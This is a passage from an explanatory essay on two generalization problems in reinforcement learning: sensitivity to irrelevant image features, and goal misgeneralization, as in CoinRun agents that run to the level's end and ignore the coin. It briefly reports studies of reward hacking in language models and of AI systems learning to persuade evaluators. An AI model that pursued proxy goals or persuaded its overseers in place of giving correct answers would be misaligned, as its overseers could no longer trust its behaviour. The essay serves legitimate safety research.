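# Nuisance invariance and goal identifiability: two generalization problems in training AI agents

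## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new situation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent, usually a neural network, so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. Designers then use the agent in situations it did not encounter in training. A robot trained in a simulator has to move across a real floor, and a driving system meets weather that was missing from its training. Success in such new situations is called generalization. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) doubt that any method can improve generalization in every case. They argue that the problem has no definite answer without assumptions about how the new situations will differ from the old, and that a method that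 helps with some differences may do harm with others.

Two kinds of failure in a new situation are easy to confuse. The agent may react to a change that should not matter, such as a picture shifted a few pixels to the left. Or it may have learned a goal that matched the designer's throughout training but differs from it afterwards. Both failures lower the test score, but they need different remedies.

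### A game with a coin

CoinRun is a small video game that researchers use to study generalization. The agent starts at the left of a level, which is a landscape of platforms, obstacles and enemies, and has to reach a coin. A program generates levels from numbers, so researchers can make as many as they want. They typically train an agent on a few hundred levels and test it on others.

At each moment the agent receives an observation, here an image of 64 by 64 coloured pixels, and picks one of 15 actions. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a neural network that gives a probability for each action. The reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the attempt, and 0 for everything else. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for a little less than early ones. The best action is the one that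 policy would choose. In CoinRun this means heading for the coin by a quick route that does not get the agent killed.

The reward in this game is correct, because the designer wants the coin and nothing else earns points. In a more familiar problem, the designer rewards the wrong thing. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but did not make the answers more correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two problems by how well the agent scores on its training reward. An agent with a badly chosen reward still scores well on it while behaving in an unwanted way, whereas an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores poorly on that reward in the new situation.

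### What to ignore and what to pursue

Paint the walls of a CoinRun level with a different texture and the best action stays the same. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use this example to explain why random textures are a fair test of an agent. Wall texture is a nuisance feature: its variation leaves the best action under the intended goal unchanged. Write b(o) for the best action on an observation o, and T for some alteration of the image. Then T touches only nuisance features if

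b(T(o)) = b(o) for every observation o.

*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) gives a stricter version, in which every action, not just the best one, must keep the same expected return when the image changes. Its example of such a change is a small random shift of the image.

Simple changes to an image can easily break the condition. Mirroring a CoinRun image moves a coin from the right to the left, so an agent that kept running right would run away from it. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) makes this point against the habit of treating such changes as harmless, which comes from image recognition, where mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change its label. The condition also depends on the goal, because b does. Coin colour is a nuisance if any coin will do, but not if the designer wants only red coins,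 even though the pixels are the same in both cases.

A feature is goal-defining if changing it changes which outcome counts as success. The coin's position is goal-defining because standing at the far wall earns 10 when the coin is there and nothing when the coin is on a ledge halfway along.

Many features belong to neither class. The position of a pit affects when the agent has to jump, so the agent can't ignore it, but it doesn't change the goal, which is still to touch the coin. Irpan and Song describe a harder case, in which gravity changes but a single observation doesn't reveal the change. The best action then differs between two levels that look alike, so a policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot be right in both. Telling the agent what to ignore or making its goal clearer would not help, because it needs more information.

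### One behaviour, two goals

Now suppose that in every training level the coin lies at the right-hand end. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" then require the same behaviour. The second is a proxy goal, which the designer does not intend but which fits the training behaviour equally well. A training set has goal ambiguity when the same behaviour is best for two goals in every level. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define it in nearly the same way, as two goals having the same set of best policies under every training condition.

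Training on ten thousand levels with new platforms and new enemies does not remove the ambiguity if the coin is always at the end. The ambiguity also remains even when one policy is best in every level. Irpan and Song say a fair test must have such a policy, and "go to the coin, wherever it is" meets that requirement. But they also note that a policy can be the best possible on the training levels without being the best on the rest.

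A distinguishing level removes the ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a level in which some policy that is best for the proxy goal does worse than the best possible under the intended goal. The definition is deliberately one-sided, because it ignores whether policies that are best for the intended goal do worse under the proxy. For example, consider a variant of CoinRun in which play continues after the agent touches the coin, and the coin sits in the middle of a corridor that every route to the end must cross. The intended goal is to get the coin and the proxy goal is to reach the end. These goals differ in this level, since an agent that wants only the coin could stop there. But every policy that runs straight to the end also picks up the coin, so it does as well as possible under the intended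 goal. In symbols, if Best(G) is the set of policies that are best for goal G in this level, Best(proxy) lies inside Best(intended). The level is therefore not distinguishing and gives no training signal against the proxy, even though the coin has moved. If the coin were on a side ledge instead, an agent that ran past it would lose 10 points, and the level would be distinguishing.

The same pattern can arise outside video games, including in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a multiple-choice task in which the reward is correct but confounded with the position of the answer. Every training example is factually and logically sound, but the examples don't separate choosing the correct answer from choosing by position.

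An older literature, on inverse reinforcement learning, studies this problem from the position of an observer who watches an agent behave and tries to infer its reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observer's uncertainty into two parts. They call the first representational unidentifiability. It concerns only how the reward is written down, and no experiment can remove it. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in scale and zero point. Amin and Singh also include here the reward that is equal everywhere, which no observation can rule out because it makes all behaviour equally good.

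The rest, experimental unidentifiability, comes from situations that the observer has not seen. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a second square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The observer can't tell which from the agent's behavior with the current walls. If the observer moves the walls, the agent's detours show that y does have value. Another arrangement shows how much, because the agent prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. An observer who can build any environment needs few of them, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. A single environment can leave large errors. In their simulations on grids of 100 squares, where the top reward was 10, the best estimate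 from one environment was still off by more than 5 in its worst square.

Only experimental unidentifiability matters for a trained agent. It makes no difference whether the agent values the coin at 20 or 10. Langosco and colleagues apply the idea to training, where an agent can learn the wrong goal if the situations that would distinguish it from the intended one occur only after training. Designers want goal identifiability, which means that the training set rules out every goal in a stated range except the intended one. The range has to be stated because no training set can rule out the same goal in different units, and because a list of rival goals may leave out the one that matters.

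### Losing the skill and losing the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that fails in two different ways in new situations. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing sensible, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent avoided every obstacle and kept following the bot, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

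The competent failure, following the bot, scored well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. More skill does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A better world model should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward estimate is wrong, it also lets the agent plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

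Nuisance features often cause capability failures, but an agent can also fail because a gap is wider than any it saw in training, and the width of a gap matters to the task. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when training does not leave the goal perfectly ambiguous. Shah and colleagues trained another agent in a small grid game where apples earn points, monsters take points away, and shields protect against monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. It did this even though training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields. These rewards distinguished the two goals, but an agent that overvalued shields lost too little reward for training to correct it. Training on 100-step episodes, which included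 stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

### Changing the picture or changing the situation

The standard treatment for nuisance features is observation augmentation. During training, the designer alters the agent's input, for example by shifting the image, but keeps the underlying situation and the target action or value the same. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the assumption behind this method, which is that a set of image changes leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer, not the learner, supplies this set as an invariance prior, an assumption built into training that certain changes in input should not change behaviour.

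Applying this treatment to the coin teaches the agent to ignore coins. Someone takes a training image with the coin at the far end, paints the coin onto a ledge instead, and keeps the old target, "run right". If the designer instead moves the coin in the game itself and the game recalculates the reward, running past the ledge earns nothing and jumping onto it earns 10, so the agent learns to go to the coin. The two images may be identical. Only the target differs, and in the second case it comes from the intended goal.

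This suggests a general claim that experiments can test. Augmentation supplies an assumption about what to ignore, while distinguishing two goals requires data in which they call for different behaviour. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a designer who suspects that the agent is running for the far wall could hide the wall in half the training images, which might weaken the agent's reliance on that proxy. But that designer has already recognised the proxy and is, in effect, supplying the assumption that the wall doesn't matter.

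### Ambiguous does not mean wrong

When the training data fit more than one goal, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues name two influences: chance, such as the random numbers with which a network starts out, and inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit its training data equally well. Because this bias may favour the intended goal, Friedl and colleagues prove only that training on ambiguous data *may* produce an agent with the wrong goal, and only for training methods that favour none of the agents that do well in training over the others. Real methods do favour some over others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to lean towards proxy goals that rest on simpler features or give reward more often along the way.

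Some of these leanings are regular enough to measure. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes that each contained one object. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. Training had not settled which of two objects to prefer, yet a single score per object predicted which one an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the held-out pairs. Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Agents that had first learned to seek one object and then another kept some of their preference for the first, and where the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

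## Shifted images in a simple game: an invariance supplied by the designer

A learner's inductive bias can lead it to a bad rule even when there is only one goal. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) describes a very simple game in which this happens. The screen is a black square of 60 by 60 pixels with a white line for a floor. The agent controls a grey rectangle that starts at the far left, with a white obstacle somewhere in its path. There are two actions. "Right" moves the rectangle one pixel, and "jump" sends it up 15 pixels along a slanting line and back down the other side. Each pixel of progress earns 1 point, up to 57 for a full crossing, and touching the obstacle ends the attempt. The researchers chose the sizes so that the rectangle clears the obstacle only if it jumps from one exact distance, and otherwise crashes.

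Levels differ in the height of the floor and the position of the obstacle, which gives 1,271 combinations. The researchers trained an agent on 6 of them and tested it on the other 1,265. It solved all 6 training levels but only 36 of the test levels, or 2.8%. They then trained on the same 6 levels with the game screen placed at a random position inside a larger black image of 80 by 80 pixels. The position stayed fixed throughout each attempt. The agent now solved up to 1,263 test levels, or 99.8%. It could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which it had never met in training.

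The larger image alone made no difference, since an agent trained with the game screen always in the same place did no better than before. Two learning algorithms gave the same pattern of results.

### Why shifting the image works

At least two rules achieve the maximum score on the 6 training levels. One is to jump whenever the obstacle is the right distance away. The other is to recognise each level by the obstacle's coordinates and memorise where to jump. Suppose the right distance is 14 pixels and the obstacle is at 34. Under either rule, the agent jumps at 20. If the obstacle is at 40, the agent jumps at 26 under the first rule, but the second doesn't specify where to jump. Both rules serve the same goal, so an agent that memorises lacks a capability rather than having the wrong goal.

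Shifting the picture u pixels to the right moves the agent from x to x + u and the obstacle from y to y + u, so the distance between them is still (y + u) − (x + u) = y − x. The correct action depends only on that distance, so it doesn't change, and the designer can attach the old target to the new image without playing the game again. Memorising becomes much harder because each of the 6 levels now comes with up to 441 sets of coordinates, while the distance rule works for all of them.

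A shift moves everything in the image together, however, so the obstacle stays the same distance from the agent's starting point. Many test levels change that distance, so the shifted images are not copies of the test levels. The arithmetic proves that the targets are correct, but the experiment had to show that the network would find the distance rule.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues write that the invariance behind the improvement "has to be enforced manually, effectively trading supervision for generalization". They also tried two methods that did not require them to specify the invariance. In the first, they trained the agent so that an update on one obstacle position would also help on another. In the second, they trained a separate network to identify the level from the agent's internal activity, and trained the agent to prevent this. Neither did better than training without augmentation.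 The second method did hide which level the agent was in, but the agent still had not learned where to jump in a new one.

### Adding the assumption to the training objective

Many agents learn a value function alongside the policy. Write π(a|o) for the probability that the policy gives to action a on observation o, and V(o) for the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The action value Q(o, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a first. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, call an alteration T optimality-invariant if it preserves all three:

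Q(T(o), a) = Q(o, a), V(T(o)) = V(o) and π(a|T(o)) = π(a|o), for every o and a.

For an agent that acts optimally, the first equation implies the second, because the value of a situation is the value of its best action. The converse doesn't hold, which matters for mirrored images.

Raileanu and colleagues built the last two equations into a training method called DrAC, short for data-regularized actor-critic. It extends PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. One round works as follows:

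1. The agent plays with its current policy and receives only unaltered images.
2. For each stored image o, the program draws a random alteration T(o), such as a crop.
3. It compares the policy's output on the two images. The policy term is the sum over all actions of π(a|o) · log[π(a|o) / π(a|T(o))], which is zero when the outputs agree.
4. It compares the two value estimates. The value term is (V(o) − V(T(o)))².
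5. It adds the two terms, multiplies the sum by 0.1 and subtracts the result from PPO's usual objective. Then it adjusts the networks to raise the total.

Suppose the policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.8 on the original image and 0.5 on the shifted one, and gives "right" the remaining probability in each case. The policy term is then about 0.19. Training treats the outputs on the original image as fixed targets, so it moves the shifted image's probabilities towards 0.8 for "jump" and 0.2 for "right".

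A simpler method would be to alter the stored images and run PPO on them, but this makes one of PPO's calculations wrong. PPO uses each batch of experience for several updates, and after the first one the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. To correct for this, PPO weights each stored action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Before any update, the ratio should be 1. But if the new probability comes from the altered image and the old one from the original, an action that had a probability of 0.8 may now have 0.2. The ratio then starts at 0.25 although the policy hasn't changed, and the update gives that action a quarter of its proper weight. Using the altered image for both probabilities is also wrong, because the agent was looking at the original when it acted. DrAC avoids the problem by using altered images only in the two extra terms.

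This error can greatly reduce an agent's score. In three games, Raileanu and colleagues removed the colour from images or passed them through a random filter. The simpler method then did far worse than PPO without augmentation, while DrAC did as well as PPO or better. When they picked the best augmentation for each game, the gap between the two methods was much smaller. On new levels, the simpler method averaged 131% of PPO's score and DrAC averaged 138%.

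### Choosing an alteration by its score

The best alteration varied from game to game, and not always predictably. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but changing the colours worked best in the first and the random filter in the second. Raileanu and colleagues therefore automated the choice in a version called UCB-DrAC. Before each update, it picks from a list of eight alterations the one with the highest value of

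R(T) + 0.1 · √(log t / N(T)),

where R(T) is the agent's average score after the last ten updates that used T, N(T) is the number of times the program has chosen T, and t counts all updates so far. The first part favours alterations that have recently worked and the second favours those it has rarely tried.

These scores come from the training levels, so the program can learn from them which alterations help in training, but not whether those alterations leave the best action unchanged. It also can't distinguish between two goals that always coincide in training. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, it is still there after any crop or change of colour.

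The researchers tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, with 200 training levels for each game. UCB-DrAC raised PPO's average score by 19% on the training levels and 40% on new ones, a record at the time. The median gain on new levels was only 18.5%, so a few games account for much of the average. Cropping the image in every game, with no search, gave a 33% gain, while choosing alterations at random gave 3%. The agents also became less sensitive to the background but did not ignore it completely. When the researchers swapped an image's background, a measure of the change in the policy's output averaged 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC.

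*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives a reason to read such percentages with care. It compares PPO agents with random play, a baseline most reports leave out. In the game Heist, agents averaged 2.88 on new levels and random play averaged 3.15, so a percentage gain over PPO there might mean very little. Scores also depend on how an agent picks its actions. In Miner, where random play scored 1.17, agents scored 5.93 when they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, as the released UCB-DrAC code does, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari trained for 8 million steps, about a third as long as Raileanu and colleagues, and does not claim that any published score is wrong.

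Recent papers still cite the method. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use DrAC as an example of explicit regularization, which penalises different outputs for the original and altered images. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk using camera images, cites DrAC as a way to make an agent less sensitive to noise.

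### Safe alterations and informed guesses

Ma and colleagues contrast optimality-invariant alterations with a stronger kind, which they call prior-based diversity. Cropping is safe in many robot simulations because the robot stands in the middle of the picture and the crop removes only the picture's edges. But small crops won't prepare the agent for a background that looks different after training, so a designer who expects such a change may alter the colours drastically or blend in unrelated photographs. This relies on a guess about what will vary later. It also makes estimates of action values noisier and can make training unstable.

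The survey concludes that the safe alterations mainly help an agent learn from less data and don't provide enough variety for new settings. The jumping game is a counterexample. Shifting its images never changes the best action, yet it raised success on new levels from 2.8% to 99.8%. The shifts worked because they varied absolute position, which the agent had wrongly relied on.

Much of the later work tries to keep the variety and reduce the instability. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes an earlier method, TLDA, that identifies the pixels that matter to the task and alters only the others. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) use a depth camera, whose output doesn't change when colours do. A network learns from the depth image which parts of the colour image to blank out. They trained the system in simulation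 and then ran it on a real robot arm without further training. The network learns what to blank out by using the training reward, so nothing trains it to keep a feature that only becomes important later.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, get variety from the game itself. In their example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour from only one arm, so it can learn to choose its move by colour, which fails on a new background. If the agent explores first, it has to find the centre from every arm under every colour, and colour no longer predicts the right move. They regard this exploration as a form of data augmentation, and argue that it works less well when the agent's value estimates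 for the extra situations are inaccurate. The shifted jumping game avoids this problem because its targets are known to be correct.

### When a mirror image needs a different action

The mirrored CoinRun image showed that a change harmless in image recognition can be wrong for an agent that has to act. For example, suppose the coin is on the right in the original image, a step towards it earns a reward of 10, and a step away ends the attempt with a reward of 0.

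| | Original image | Mirrored image |
|---|---|---|
| Value of stepping right | 10 | 0 |
| Value of stepping left | 0 | 10 |
| Value of the situation | 10 | 10 |

Mirroring the image doesn't change the value of the situation, so DrAC's value term would be correct, but its policy term would wrongly train the agent to step right in both images. Mirroring the action as well fixes this. If M mirrors the image and S swaps left and right, then Q(M(o), S(a)) = Q(o, a).

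Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pix2Act*, distinguish invariant action augmentation, which changes the image and keeps the action, from equivariant action augmentation, which transforms both together. Their system controls a robot arm and represents its movements as paths drawn in the camera image, so rotating the image and the path together produces a valid new example. It succeeded in 75.2% of attempts on average across ten simulated tasks, against 63.1% for the next best system, although the systems differ in more than their augmentation. *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to cross difficult ground, likewise defines mirrored versions of both the observation and the action. Swapping actions works only if the task is symmetrical. The jumping game has no "left" action, so no swap could make a mirrored image a valid example there.

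This mistake still occurs in practice. *SIGMA* (2026) trains a model to find the edited part of a picture from a written instruction. The training program mirrored half the pictures but didn't change the instructions, so "left" could refer to the wrong side. About 2.9% of training examples were at risk. The corrected program doesn't mirror pictures whose instructions name a side.

An agent can score well even when trained with an invalid alteration. In the Procgen game BossFight, mirroring gave the best results of the eight alterations on new levels, even though DrAC does not swap the actions to match. Mirroring may have helped by making the training images harder to memorise.

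*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the effect of random recolouring in a version of the jumping game with 286 levels, 18 of them for training. When the training levels were spread widely, the agent solved 50.7% of test levels with random recolouring, compared with 17.8% with standard regularization. The researchers then changed the rules so that the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Here the same recolouring made the agent worse at new red levels, because it taught the agent to ignore colour.

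### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use cause and effect to explain what the designer has to know. Their example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. The country where a photograph is taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so camels mostly appear on sand and cows on grass. The program may learn to recognise sand instead of camels. One way to break the link is to intervene by taking a cow to a desert and photographing it there. Randomly changing the colours of existing photographs is an easier way to imitate such an intervention.

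The imitation is exact under one condition. Let f be the process that produces an image from landscape features h and animal features k. Altering the finished image must give the same result as changing the landscape before taking the photograph:

alter(f(h, k)) = f(changed h, k).

The jumping game meets this condition because shifting the finished image gives the same result as drawing the game elsewhere on the larger screen. Recolouring a photograph of an animal meets it only roughly, because the animal changes colour too.

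The designer must therefore know which features are effects of the target, here the kind of animal, and leave those alone. Ilse and colleagues admit that in real applications there is usually no way to check this. Accuracy fell when they used every alteration on their list instead of choosing among them. On images of handwritten digits at various angles, a program trained with rotation, a suitable alteration, was right 95.9% of the time, but with all ten alterations this fell to 70.5%. On a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 58.8%. An alteration can do harm even if it keeps the label correct. Rotation alone did serious damage in the second case, although a rotated dog is still a dog, because dogs are usually upright and the program had been using that as a clue.

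They also propose automating part of the choice by training a classifier to tell which source an image came from, such as photographs or sketches, and selecting the alterations that make this hardest. The designer still has to provide the list of alterations. The test also doesn't measure what else an alteration destroys, so blanking out the whole image would score perfectly because it hides the source.

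The designer's knowledge does not have to be complete. In a simulation with five useful and five unwanted features, augmentation that altered at least three of the unwanted ones gave better predictions than no augmentation, even when it also damaged some useful ones.

One of their own experiments suggests that the rule about effects is too strict. They coloured digits according to the label, so colour was an effect of the target, and then largely reversed the link between colour and label in the test set. Test accuracy was 17.1% without augmentation and 74.1% when they randomly changed the hue and shifted the image. Ignoring colour helped because its link to the label changed in the test set. If the link had held, the hue changes would have removed useful information.

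## CoinRun: a coin that is always at the end of the level

In the jumping game, the agent had only one goal to learn, but without augmentation it had no rule for reaching it in new levels. CoinRun can produce the opposite failure, an agent that crosses new levels skilfully but goes to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The platforms, enemies and pits varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

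The agent learned to reach the end reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

The agent had learned to run and jump by training on varied levels, and Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization depends on such variety. An agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise a sequence of moves, so it would fail in a new level. Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't correct the goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and a pool of nearly 100 million training levels, and got the same result when they averaged over ten training runs.

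### Coins collected by accident

An agent that crosses a level from left to right will touch many coins that it isn't looking for, so its score on levels with moved coins needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often an agent would have touched it anyway. Agents trained with the coin at the end missed the coin less often when it was visible, so it may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues found almost no such influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

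Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report results for a different baseline, a program that learns nothing and randomly moves right, jumps right or moves down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels with moved coins. An agent trained in the usual way got it in 59.13% of 50,000 such levels, and Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the difference comes only from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the agent's 59% might look like evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall even though the coin was in view behind the agent.

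### Moving a few of the coins

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with different percentages of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. At 2%, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test, and higher percentages made this rarer still. The experiment first appeared in a blog post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. One reader, adamShimi, took the graph there to show that 2% had cut the failure to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose, and wondered whether they had learned that running right was not enough before they had the skill to do anything else.

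Two rough calculations help to explain how so few levels can have such an effect. If an agent that runs right misses about 45% of moved coins, as the simple program did, then ignoring the coin in 2% of levels costs it

0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per attempt,

out of a possible 10. That is a very small loss, but the agent meets it many times. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), who introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to solve a level. At that rate, 200 million steps contain between 400,000 and 4 million attempts, of which 8,000 to 80,000 would have a moved coin.

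Coins don't have to move far from the end of the level during training if many of them move. Shah and colleagues placed coins at random within the last 20% of the level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere. They chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so about two thirds of these coins were not at the end. Neither 20% nor 2% is a general threshold. In a maze game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on randomly drawn levels gave poor results when few levels had a moved target, no matter how far from its usual corner the target could be.

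### Two proxies in one agent

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's policy separately from its value function, or critic. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels affected the estimate most, and the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

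To test the policy, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin lay during training, but the agent kept going.

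The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. PPO uses the critic's estimates to train the policy, but training did not expose this difference because an agent that always moved right also reached the wall, where the attempt ended. A designer who examined only the critic would have misidentified the proxy that the policy had learned.

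jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the policy learned to go right because this is simple as a rule about actions. The agent has to recognise obstacles to survive, but it doesn't have to recognise a coin or a wall. Brown and Young found a related effect in their maze agents. If the second object that an agent learned to seek shared a feature with the first, the agent valued its other feature much less than it otherwise would have. A feature that already leads to reward can apparently prevent an agent from learning about another that appears alongside it.

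Even the agent's internal activity may not represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. When the first agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin.

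They then trained a separate policy to decide when the expert should take over. Given the screen, this policy called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the first agent's internal activity, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it. It had learned to call the expert near ledges instead, where many coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity probably doesn't represent the coin.

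Other evidence is less clear. An earlier study of a CoinRun network found an internal feature that seemed to detect coins and raise the value estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, but several features still responded to images containing coins. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier study, pointed out that the network came from a slightly different version of the game, so more than the coin's position had changed.

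Langosco and colleagues also propose a general method for deciding whether a failing agent is pursuing a goal, which compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is trying to reach some goal from a long list, and the second is that it follows a fixed rule linking each observation to an action. If the reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. They checked this on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the CoinRun result relies on tests such as the permeable wall.

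### Why altered images fit both goals

Suppose a designer trains the CoinRun agent with observation augmentation and leaves every coin at the end. Let c be a policy that seeks the coin and r a policy that runs right, avoiding obstacles equally well. Write c(o) and r(o) for the actions they choose on an observation o, and let T be an alteration such as a change of colours. Three equations then hold for every training image:

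- c(o) = r(o), because the coin is at the right-hand end.
- c(T(o)) = c(o), because new colours don't change where the coin is.
- r(T(o)) = r(o), because new colours don't change which way is right.

Together they give

c(T(o)) = c(o) = r(o) = r(T(o)).

Both policies choose the action that the designer assigned to the altered image. If the target for a recoloured image is "jump", for example, both policies jump. Every augmented example therefore fits both goals, no matter how many are added.

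The same holds for a consistency penalty like the one that Raileanu and colleagues use in DrAC. Each policy gives the same output on the original and altered images, so the policy term is zero for c and for r. The value term is also zero, because a change of colour doesn't alter the reward that either can expect. If J is the usual training objective and P the penalty, then

J(c) − 0.1 · P(c) = J(c) = J(r) = J(r) − 0.1 · P(r).

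A larger weight than 0.1 would change nothing, since it would multiply zero.

By this argument, the training data stay ambiguous, but augmentation might still affect which goal a real network learns by altering the network's inductive bias. Random textures could make the end wall harder to recognise and so favour the coin. They could also obscure the coin, which, as Trinh and colleagues note, takes up very few pixels. A designer who saw only the training scores could not tell which had happened.

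### Alterations that affect only the proxy

An alteration can separate two goals if it changes what the proxy policy does and leaves the intended policy alone:

c(T(o)) = c(o), but r(T(o)) ≠ r(o).

Training with the old target then penalises the proxy. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows this in image classification. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats using only bright dogs and dark cats, so it could classify the training pictures by animal or by brightness. They then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Without augmentation, the network was right on 95.0% of training pictures and 40.3% of test pictures. Passing the training pictures through filters with random settings, which changed colours and textures but left the animal's shape visible, raised test accuracy to 84.4%. An ordinary random adjustment of brightness, contrast and saturation raised it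 to only 43.5%, so an alteration of the right general kind may still be much less effective.

Lee and colleagues point out that their method, unlike some earlier ones, doesn't need labels for which pictures are bright and which are dark. But the designer still had to decide that colour and texture were irrelevant and shape was not. If the task had been to sort photographs by brightness, the same filters would have destroyed the information the network needed. Choosing what to alter means specifying the proxy, though the description can be as broad as "anything to do with colour". A designer can therefore remove a proxy without having noticed it, as long as it belongs to a group of features the designer has already judged irrelevant.

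That possibility doesn't help against "go right" in CoinRun. The policy r depends only on the obstacles in its way, so an alteration that leaves them alone doesn't change its action, which already matches the old target. An alteration that hides a pit would change what both r and c do, and the old target would be wrong for both. So no valid alteration that keeps the old action can count against running right.

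### Five changes to the training data

The table below applies this reasoning to five changes a designer might make. Its entries are deduced from the definitions, not measured in experiments. They assume policies that follow their goals perfectly, a coin that stays recognisable, and new coin positions off the agent's usual path. "Fits" means the policy would choose the target action, or earn the full reward, on the changed data.

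| Change | "Get the coin" | "Go right" | "Go to the far wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the colours, keep the action | Fits | Fits | Fits |
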